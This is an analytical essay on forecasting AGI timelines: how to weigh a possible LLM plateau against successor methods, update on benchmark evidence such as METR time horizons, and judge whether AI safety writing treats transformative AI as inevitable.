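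Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. They rose between model generations, but this was only one task, and the cost of human work on it is very uncertain. METR would need to repeat the test on newer models to show whether the horizon keeps rising.

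Investment helps distinguish an input limit from a capability plateau mainly through its timing. Spending levels off before progress slows at an input limit, whereas at a capability plateau investors leave after models disappoint. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, Világgazdaság reports. Technology giants that run large cloud services and data centres accounted for $279 billion, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. But in three months the extra interest that lenders demand rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. Lenders are treating companies with steady income much better, so borrowing costs may become an input limit for some developers long before they affect all of them.

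Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covers a Stanford study that concluded that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The article appeared twelve days before OpenAI published the fastest fall in pretraining loss in its series. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because spending can produce better models and still lose money. Share prices are a worse guide to what models can do. According to *AI #196*, the market fell sharply in November, around when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

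### Tests named in advance

Some optimists and sceptics have made predictions whose failure could count against their views. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which would take the horizon's growth from tenfold a year back towards the threefold pace of the years before 2024. From 40 hours in autumn 2026, the horizon would reach 400 hours a year later with tenfold growth and 120 hours with threefold growth. METR should be able to distinguish these if it keeps the same tasks. The same post gave a median of three years to AGI, so a slowdown would not show that the sceptics were right.

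Pachocki's forecast of new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 is a weak test, because almost any impressive result could count. OpenAI could strengthen it by publishing a list of tasks that its models at 0.76 fail. His prediction about pretraining itself is firmer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* quotes him as saying that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027". Starting from 0.76 in late 2026, the loss would fall to about 0.59 by the end of 2027 at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for this year, or about 0.74 at the earlier pace. Such advances should bring the loss below 0.59, unless its floor is higher or developers adopt the limits Pachocki proposes.

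Naam's test is whether agents become reliable at real work as quickly as they improve on benchmarks. If his 16-minute figure for OpenAI's agents at 80% success doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a 40-hour work week in a little over two years. If it kept growing by about a third every seven months, as the rough curves fitted to OpenAI's data suggest, it would take more than ten years. Forecasters should be able to tell the two paces apart by October 2027, when the faster one would give about 2 hours 40 minutes and the slower one about 25 minutes.

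## Putting a plateau into a forecast

Most of these tests will take at least another year, and people who have to plan for AGI can't wait for them. They can make one forecast for the case where the current approach is enough to reach AGI, make another for the case where it isn't, and weight the two:

P(AGI by T) = p × F(T) + (1 − p) × G(T)

Here p is the chance that the current approach is enough. F(T) is the chance that AGI exists by year T if the current approach is enough, and G(T) is the chance if AGI needs a successor approach. All three have to use the same definition of AGI, and F should include the possibility that some other method reaches AGI first.

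A forecaster who expects capabilities to plateau below AGI should lower p, because such a plateau means the current approach isn't enough. An input limit mostly lowers F, because progress would pick up again if the supply of money or chips did. Uneven progress could lower F if the lagging abilities catch up slowly, or p if they never do.

Debates about LLMs are usually about p, but p affects the forecast only to the extent that F and G differ. If F is 80% and G is 70%, cutting p from 90% to 10% lowers the forecast only from 79% to 71%. Someone who is sure that LLMs will fail therefore still has to estimate how long a successor would take.

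### How soon a successor might arrive

In May 2026, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten using Lindy's Law to estimate the time until another discovery as important as the transformer. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer dates from 2017, so nine years had passed without such a discovery, and the rule suggests about nine more.

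The rule follows from assuming that today is a random point in the gap between two discoveries. If t years have passed since the last one, the next arrives within x years only if those t years make up at least t/(t + x) of the whole gap. A random point falls that late in the gap with probability

1 − t/(t + x) = x/(x + t)

With t = 9, the chance of a comparable discovery is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. It reaches 75% after 27 years and 90% after 81. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. He concludes that even people who think LLMs are the wrong path should take the possibility of AGI around 2030 seriously.

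A new method would also need time to scale up. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into building up the computing power that laboratories now have. If scaling up takes two years, the discovery must come by 2030 to produce AGI by 2032. That leaves four years from 2026, so G(2032) is 4/13, or 31%.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that F(2032) is 80%. Two forecasters who disagree sharply about LLMs would then get:

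- p = 0.7: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 65%
- p = 0.3: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 46%

The second forecaster thinks LLMs will probably fall short of AGI, yet gives AGI almost an even chance of arriving by 2032. A forecaster who set p to zero would still give it a 31% chance by then.

### How far to trust the rule

The 31% rests on a single interval, the nine years since 2017. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with layers of units between its input and output), the same rule would have given a 50% chance of a comparable discovery by 1985. The next entry on Alexander's list, deep learning, didn't come until 2010. The rule would have given about a one-in-five chance of a wait at least that long, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows how wide a range of waits the rule allows.

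The list is a matter of choice. It leaves out backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight, which became popular in the 1980s. Adding it would split the 43-year gap into two of about 20 years each. People also tend to ask about the next paradigm during the boom that follows a discovery, rather than at a random moment. That boom may come early in the gap, in which case the rule makes the wait look too short.

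The table shows how other assumptions change the illustrative forecast, with F(2032) still at 80%.

| Assumption | G(2032) | Forecast if p = 0.7 | Forecast if p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One discovery as large as the transformer | 31% | 65% | 46% |
| One as large as deep learning | 20% | 62% | 38% |
| One as large as the multi-layer perceptron, with nothing comparable since 1967 | 6% | 58% | 28% |
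| Two as large as the transformer | 9% | 59% | 31% |
| Scaling up takes five years | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Research effort halves | 18% | 61% | 37% |
| AI doubles the pace of the search | 47% | 70% | 57% |

The optimist's forecast varies by 12 percentage points and the sceptic's by 29, so someone who doubts LLMs has more reason than the optimist to study the alternatives.

The row for two discoveries assumes they arrive at a constant but unknown rate. Alexander's formula also follows from this assumption, which makes the chance of at least two discoveries in four years 31% squared, or about 9%. Even a discovery as large as the transformer might not be enough for AGI. If only half of such discoveries would be enough, G falls to about 18%.

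Alexander expects laboratories to switch to another method within months of a plateau, but thinks they have little reason to gamble on a new method while LLMs keep improving. If he is right, the nine years since 2017 are weak evidence of how hard the next discovery is, because few people with large budgets have needed one.

But a plateau could also scare off investors. A laboratory that had borrowed heavily to build data centres for LLMs might have no money left to try something else, which would slow the search. Early research is fairly cheap, so a crash would probably do more harm to the scaling up of a new method. If scaling up took five years again, as it did for the transformer, G(2032) would fall to 10%. The chips would still exist after a crash, though, and a new company might be able to rent them cheaply.

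AI itself could speed up the search for new methods. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, which is some evidence for this. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks within existing methods, and an agent that is excellent at tuning a training run may be little help in finding a replacement for the transformer.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second, because research also needs experiments, which could run short of computing power even if AI labour became almost free. The doubling rules out the most pessimistic views he has seen economists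 endorse, in which the need for experiments would already have held progress back, but a bottleneck could still appear a little later. He adds that some algorithms may only show their value in very large training runs, which no number of capable agents could replace.

### Updating on evidence

Forecasters can revise p with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

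The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence was if the current approach is enough, divided by how probable it was if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. They then see evidence that was three times as likely if the approach is enough as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 1, and p becomes 75%. With the illustrative F and G above, the forecast for 2032 rises from 55% to 68%.

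METR's time horizon could provide such evidence. Suppose the forecaster gives it a 60% chance of reaching 400 hours by autumn 2027 if the current approach is enough, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Reaching 400 hours would then raise p to 75%, and missing it would lower p to 33%. The forecaster has to choose the 60% and 20% beforehand, because it is very easy to believe afterwards that one expected the result all along.

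The 20% figure suits a sceptic who expects capabilities to plateau soon. Someone who expects uneven progress would predict that models keep improving at tasks a computer can check, and might give 400 hours a 50% chance even if the current approach can't reach AGI. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the same result moves p from 50% to 55%. This is why some sceptics changed their minds after the very high benchmark scores of 2026, while others barely changed theirs. The second group would learn more from ratings of how well models do work that needs judgment.

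Benchmarks that measure similar things can't each count in full. Suppose three benchmarks rise, and each rise alone would have a ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27 to 1, which raises p from 50% to 96%. But METR's time horizon and the Epoch index both depend heavily on checkable tasks, so once one of them has risen, the others are likely to rise whether or not LLMs can reach AGI. If the chance of each further rise is 95% when LLMs can reach AGI and 90% when they can't, each adds a ratio of only about 1.06. The first rise then takes p from 50% to 75%, and the other two together raise it to 77%.

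The same goes for news. In July 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours went through the year's evidence item by item and moved his date for AGI about a year earlier. He was right to give no weight to the four-month doubling of METR's time horizon, because he had already expected it. His five reasons for an earlier date included useful agents arriving a year early, AI companies' revenue growing very fast, and Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its research. These three overlap a good deal, because better agents were largely why companies paid more for AI and why Anthropic's researchers got more out of it.

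Expert opinions overlap too. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026) responded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) followed with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, and Davidson followed on 12 November. Cotra works at METR, though she had no part in the assessment, and she thanked Lifland and his co-author Kokotajlo for comments on her post. A reader of all three posts learned of one new piece of evidence and several informed opinions about what it means.

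### Slower growth in computing power

Even a forecaster who is confident that the current approach is enough has to consider how fast its inputs will grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find over time. Since the horizon and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady rates until 2025, the model implies that

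growth of the horizon = c × growth of computing power

where c is a constant that they estimate from past data. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

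These dates quickly became outdated. A work month is about 167 hours, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a work month in spring 2027. Even if the pace had halved when Astra came out, they would reach it by about the end of 2027. So a slowdown starting in 2028 might come too late to delay this milestone at 50% success, although it could still matter a great deal for higher reliability and longer projects.

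The evidence for the constant c is reasonable but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon rose with training compute at much the same rate in both. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because developers had not increased the training text along with the size of the network. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

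The model's biggest assumption is that progress in algorithms depends on compute and not on the amount of research labour. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster on the same chips. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against this assumption. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration. If the pace of progress can double while training compute grows at its old rate, the two aren't strictly proportional. But compute for experiments may have grown faster than compute for training, and the model counts both.

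Wiblin expects AI companies to grow more slowly from around 2030. They have expanded quickly partly by taking over chip and memory production that used to go to phones, games and other computers. By 2030 they will be using so much of it that they can grow only about as fast as the factories do. On this view, F should rise steeply until about 2030 and more gently afterwards, so a forecaster shouldn't spread the chance of AGI evenly over the years.

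If slower growth cut F(2032) from 80% to 60% in the earlier example, the optimist's forecast would fall from 65% to 51%, and the sceptic's from 46% to 40%. An input limit lowers the optimist's forecast more because more of it depends on LLMs. In practice G would also fall, since experiments with new methods need computing power too.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work is another reason to lower F. It could last for years even if the current approach is eventually enough, because high reliability might take much longer to reach.

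### What forecasters have done in practice

In a 2020 report on how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, Cotra made one of the best-known attempts to allow for error. She used six comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime and the computation that evolution did to produce it. She divided 90% of her probability among them and left 10% for the possibility that none was right.

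If that 10% never leads to transformative AI, her method is the same as setting p to 90% and G to zero. The total can then never exceed 90%, but the median moves only slightly, because the main model has to reach 56% instead of 50%. An allowance like this can only make the forecast later. Her median was around 2050, and she has since moved to much earlier dates. By spring 2026 she expected AI research "parity" in early 2030, meaning that a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to 2020's AI. Parity is a lower bar than transformative AI, so the two dates aren't directly comparable, but the main error in her 2020 model seems to have been forecasting too late, which the 10% didn't allow for.

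Davidson tried to do without any model of the technology in a 2021 report. He asked what chance an outsider should give to AGI knowing only that people had been trying since 1956 and had not succeeded. His method leads to almost the same formula as Alexander's, with one extra term:

chance within x years = x/(x + t + b)

The term b represents how hard the goal looked at the start. Davidson's central assumption was about a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, so b is about 300. With 70 years of failure by 2026, this gives a 6/376, or 1.6%, chance of AGI in the next six years. Alexander's version has no such term because he starts from a discovery that did happen and estimates only the chance of another like it.

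Davidson meant the 1.6% figure as a starting point to combine with other evidence. It would be a strange final forecast in 2026 because it ignores everything that LLMs can do. Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years, which gives higher figures because the field has grown so fast. If research effort has grown by 20% a year and continues to, the next four years will contain more research than the last nine. Counting effort in Alexander's rule would then raise the chance of a comparable discovery in those four years from 31% to 57%. Alexander counts years because, in most fields, extra researchers roughly make up for discoveries getting harder to find. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so he expects the next discovery to come sooner than his rule predicts.

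Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts are an example of frequent updating. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. That August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut these to 15% and 45%. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might raise models' time horizon, as measured by METR, to eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

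His reasoning relied heavily on one milestone, 80% success on month-long tasks. To reach it by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average. He thought that was much too fast to expect and predicted about 170 days. One commenter asked at the time whether he was reading too much into a single release, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. METR has since put the doubling time at 89 days in January 2026 and about 110 in November, though for tasks at 50% success rather than 80%.

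In spring 2026 Greenblatt reversed the change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, and that of research parity, which is slightly easier, at 30%. Several models had beaten his expectations. He had also given agents large software projects with results that were easy to check, and they had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Time horizons on such tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected them to be about 4 times as long.

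The news of early 2025 roughly halved Greenblatt's odds of full automation by 2029, and later news roughly doubled them. That left him about where he had started, with over a year less left before the deadline. Honest forecasts should move in both directions, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But it suggests that a reader shouldn't make much of a ten-point change after one model release, and Greenblatt himself called the new numbers unstable. According to Zvi, METR's estimate for Anthropic exceeded Greenblatt's expectations again in the autumn.

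Redwood Research also warns that in a forecast with several stages, subtracting one median from another makes the last stage look slower than the forecaster expects it to be. Greenblatt's median for research parity is early 2031, and his median for AI that beats top experts at everything is about three and a half years later. Yet if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second milestone only about 1.75 years after it. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up to push the later median back. If parity comes early, the next stage will probably be quick too, for much the same reasons.

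The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues define this milestone as roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI.

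Such a system would make p much less important, because it could look for the successor approach itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one exists by 2028 and that, if it does, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032, whatever method AGI requires. G(2032) then rises from 31% to 60%. The optimist's forecast becomes 74% and the sceptic's 66%, so the gap between them shrinks from about 20 points to 8.

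A sceptic has reason to question the 60%, though. G describes a world in which the current approach has fallen short, and whatever LLMs lack in that world might be what a researcher needs. If Ruthenis is right that LLMs can't form new concepts, they could speed up every routine part of AI research and still fail to find the next transformer.

### A chance close to zero

Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. For that to be right, both halves of the formula have to be below 0.1%. If F(2032) is 80%, p has to be below about 1 in 800. By Alexander's rule, a 0.1% chance of a comparable discovery in four years would make sense only if the field had gone almost 4,000 years without one. G could also be below 0.1% if AGI needed at least six discoveries as large as the transformer.

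These sceptics often point to failed predictions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists. Driverless cars have also taken far longer than many engineers promised. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a poor basis for a probability of 0.1%. If 20 comparable predictions had all failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that the next one succeeds, would give 1 in 22, or 4.5%. An estimate of 0.1% would take about a thousand failures.

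A very low forecast also leaves almost no room for the forecaster to be wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure of the argument behind the 0.1%, and would say 20% if that argument were wrong. The overall forecast should then be about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even 95% confidence would be bold, given how many arguments about what LLMs can't do have needed revision since 2022.

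Evidence also has little effect on a forecaster who starts at 0.1%. A result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as it is otherwise would raise the forecast to only 0.3%. It would take seven independent results of that strength to raise it above 50%, and independent results are rare.

A strict definition of AGI can justify a lower forecast. Someone who requires AGI to learn any new skill from as few examples as a person needs should have a smaller p than someone who only requires it to do desk jobs well. Suppose such a sceptic sets p at 5% and F(2032) at 30%. If they think AGI otherwise needs three discoveries as large as the transformer, G(2032) is about 3% and the forecast is about 4%. These assumptions are pessimistic but coherent, and they still give a chance of AGI about forty times as high as 0.1%.

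## Does AI safety writing assume that transformative AI is inevitable?

AI safety researchers try to stop AI from causing serious harm, and many concentrate on future systems that could escape human control. Some of the sceptics who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1% say that these researchers treat such systems as inevitable. This could mean that safety writers never mention a plateau in AI progress, that they give it too little probability, or that they spend money and effort as if it couldn't happen. Each charge needs different evidence, because a writer could do any one of these without the others.

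### What the critics object to

One sceptic used to assume that people who worried so much about AGI had good answers to the arguments about the limits of LLMs, but came to suspect that most of them had never thought about those arguments or even heard of them.

The same sceptic thinks safety research on AI that nobody has built is nearly worthless, because researchers have no data. The sceptic compares it to studying how a drug affects the mind when nobody can make the drug and no known molecule resembles it. On this view, researchers would learn more from one year of experiments than from a century of thought, so they should wait. The sceptic thinks six months of study once humanoid robots made up 1% of the economy would be worth more than five years of study before there were any.

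This is a good argument against very detailed plans for unknown machines. It is weaker for AI in 2026, because researchers can experiment on LLMs now, and because waiting is safe only if useful evidence arrives well before the danger. METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a researcher who waited for clearer signs might not have five years left.

A more radical objection draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Critics who follow the physicist David Deutsch apply this argument to AGI and conclude that no trend line can show when, or whether, anyone will invent it. On this view, forecasters who admit that they may have the date wrong are still assuming that someone will invent AGI.

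Popper's point holds for the content of a discovery, but forecasters rarely need to know the content. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts didn't need to know the proof to estimate the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Popper's argument also counts against confident denials. If nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can know that the missing idea for AGI is more than six years away. At least one sceptic has inconsistently combined this reasoning with an estimate below 0.1%.

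In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "technological determinism", the idea that a technology itself determines what happens to society. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their case doesn't depend on a plateau. They expect the effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity similarly did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

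This seems right for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly, but less right for AI companies. OpenAI's researchers used their agents 11 times as much in October 2026 as in May, and a company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a sudden moment when AI starts improving itself. That fits what METR has found at Anthropic so far, although a gradual process can still be fast.

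*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. Critics of AI safety similarly attribute belief in doom to a taste for exciting stories, but neither explanation is evidence about AI.

### Six influential texts

The first charge is the easiest to check. Two of the best-known warnings are very short, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes both. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause large AI experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

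The other four are longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The *AI 2027* scenario came out in 2025, as did the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a review of the evidence written for governments.

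| Text | Main claim | Kind of claim | On a plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter | Nonhuman minds might eventually outnumber and replace people | Possible | Nothing |
| Extinction statement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | A priority, with no probability or date | Nothing |
| *Situational Awareness* | AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Probable | Discusses a shortage of data, and expects inputs to grow more slowly after about 2030 |
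| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses people | One detailed scenario, with separate forecasts that give ranges | None in the story, but the forecasts allow much later dates |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | Conditional on someone building it, categorical about the result | Gives no date, and doesn't need LLMs to be the route |
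| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI could bring serious risks, and its progress to 2030 is uncertain | Conditional, with several possible courses | Treats a slowdown or plateau as one plausible course |

Four of the six therefore allow for slower progress in some form. The other two are an open letter and a single sentence, and neither claims that superintelligence is certain. People who work on policy had also heard the warning that progress could slow by 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the history of machine learning was "littered with short-lived trends" and that developers might run out of good text or find computing power too expensive.

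The charge is stronger against *AI 2027*, because a story can follow only one path. Someone who reads the scenario but not the forecasts sees one breakthrough after another and no disappointing model. But Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, conceded in a debate with Kapoor that Kapoor's much slower prediction was plausible, as dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, so it could be true even if AI progress plateaus before superintelligence. But they also want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The conditional claim can't justify that alone, because a halt makes sense only if someone would otherwise have a fair chance of building it.

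### How much probability a plateau gets

Most safety writers who make forecasts leave a substantial chance that AGI won't arrive soon, even when they give high probabilities that it will. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 35 to 65% for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028, which leaves at least 35% for later dates or never. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which leaves two-thirds for later or never.

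Readers can't tell what the remaining probability covers. A forecaster who gives 50% to AGI before 2028 might otherwise expect it in 2029, or might think there is a large chance that LLMs will stall and nothing will replace them for decades. Cotra's 2020 report did at least assign 10% to the possibility that none of its models was right. Few safety writers publish a separate probability that the current approach will fail, so the second charge is partly fair as a complaint about how they report their views.

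The criticism is less fair if it means that all AI safety writers expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence. Byrnes and Ruthenis are both very worried about AI, and both think LLMs will fall short of superintelligence.

The evidence should settle whether the typical estimate is too low, and over the last year forecasters have more often given a slowdown too much weight than too little. In July 2025, Brookings argued that policymakers had plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary technician. It cited the AAAI survey, GPT-4.5's modest gains and Apple's puzzle experiment. By October 2026, on OpenAI's own estimate, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Brookings was wrong to treat a disappointing half-year as a reason to expect a long delay, but its claim that developers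 would eventually have to deal with the risk still seems right.

### When a warning is worth its cost

The third charge concerns action, which even a modest probability may be enough to justify. Byrnes points out that people keep heaters away from curtains even though a fire isn't guaranteed. He thinks a disaster with a 10% chance of happening, or even 1%, would usually be worth working to prevent.

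A rough calculation shows how much the probability matters. Suppose that AGI, if it arrives by 2032, has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a $10 billion safety programme would remove a hundredth of that risk. With 8 billion people alive,

expected lives saved = P(AGI) × 5% × 1% × 8 billion

The first row below uses the probability from the earlier example of a forecaster who thinks LLMs will probably fall short. The second uses the pessimistic but coherent sceptic's probability, and the third uses the sceptics' limit of 0.1%.

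| Chance of AGI by 2032 | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | 1.84 million | $5,400 |
| 4% | 160,000 | $62,500 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | $2.5 million |

The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, while American regulators will usually accept a safety rule that costs $10 million per life saved. On these assumptions, a government could fund the programme even at a probability of 0.1%, but a donor choosing between charities would need a probability near 46%. The dispute about plateaus therefore matters more to donors than to governments, at least for a programme of this size.

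But the other two numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. That seems too strong, because a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. Still, their objection is a good reason not to take the last column literally.

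The programme could also do harm. Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* (2024), argued that fixing the faults of current models makes AI companies more attractive to investors, which speeds up the work that safety researchers fear. If there is a 60% chance that the programme removes 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 1%, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the 1% reduction were certain, and each life saved costs five times as much. Someone replied to Fowler that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved very badly and people found it charming, so bad behaviour may not put investors off much.

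The formula multiplies the probability of extinction by 8 billion, so anyone can use it to make a tiny chance look more important than every ordinary cause. At one in ten million, the result would depend almost entirely on guesses that nobody can check, and it is reasonable to ignore it. A 4% chance is large enough to take seriously, since homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that in any one year.

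#### The cost of a false alarm

A halt to advanced AI would cost far more than a research programme. If it cost $1 trillion, 100 times as much as the programme above, it would have to remove the entire risk to reduce risk as much per dollar. The sceptic who objects to research without data similarly argues that weak evidence might justify a small budget, but not a worldwide ban that armies would enforce.

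Beyond the financial cost, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the effects of "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows. Only employees of a few companies could do the safety research that needs full access to a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

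Some writers prefer measures that would help whether AI stalls or becomes superintelligent, such as early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. People who disagree completely about AGI could support these measures. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* admits that governments have been reluctant to invest in them. The US federal government is slow at ordinary policymaking, and politicians find it easier to justify rules for AI companies than for society at large.

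No measure of this kind settles what to do about open models, whose weights anyone can download. If AI is a normal technology, open models increase competition and help defenders, but if a model could become uncontrollable, publishing its weights would be an irreversible mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open models while preparing to change course. The probability of a plateau makes the most practical difference here, because whether encouraging open models is helpful or dangerous depends on which future occurs.

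#### A successor with the same dangers

Safety writers also reply that a plateau in LLMs would not remove the danger, because another method might reach AGI instead. Alexander's rule of thumb gave about a 31% chance of this by 2032. Most arguments about the danger concern what a very capable system would do, whether or not it is a transformer. Some don't even require the system to misbehave. If AI could replace most workers, whoever controlled it would need other people much less, and might care less about their rights.

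This reply is strong against anyone who infers from the faults of LLMs that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't show that a successor would be equally dangerous. One opposing argument is that commercial pressure may favour safer designs, because companies want products they can steer and the most frightening designs tend to be hard to steer. Deutsch's followers go much further. They think that a real AGI would be a person whose moral understanding would grow with its knowledge, and that people should treat it as a collaborator. But knowledgeable people have done terrible things, and a system could understand why murder is wrong without caring.

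### If the AI boom is a bubble

People outside safety research also act as if AGI were coming. An essay published by O'Reilly says that this belief has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations. If the belief is wrong, investors will lose far more than donors to AI safety will, but safety researchers may get much of the blame.

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety for many years, considered this possibility around the end of 2025 in *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*. Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He saw many signs of a bubble: low business returns from generative AI, no surge in new software, no mass unemployment, continued hallucinations, and AI companies losing money while spending more and more on computing power. He also thought the best models were improving only slowly outside coding.

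Armstrong reasoned that if LLMs were a quick route to AGI, there would be no bubble, so a bubble would mean that they weren't. But his own account of how a bubble could form weakens this inference. He notes that open models are only months behind the best ones, perhaps a year, so competitors could offer something similar cheaply and keep prices down. AI could then transform the economy without making its developers rich, and a company could go bankrupt even if it were close to AGI.

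He expected a crash to badly damage public trust. OpenAI and Anthropic had told people that LLMs were leading to AGI, and the public would come to see warnings about AGI as a way to sell shares. Funders and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would avoid the field. He also expected benefits, since researchers would have more time and could use LLMs to help with alignment.

He advised researchers to prepare for a hostile period without giving up. They should show that the alignment problem already exists in today's products, for example when a recommendation algorithm exploits people's weaknesses to keep them watching. They should also work more closely with people who study AI's present harms, publicly criticise anyone who exaggerated, and work out why LLMs had not led to AGI. People can claim of almost any promising method that it will soon lead to an AI improving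 itself to superhuman levels, so researchers need a way to recognise in advance what will block this.

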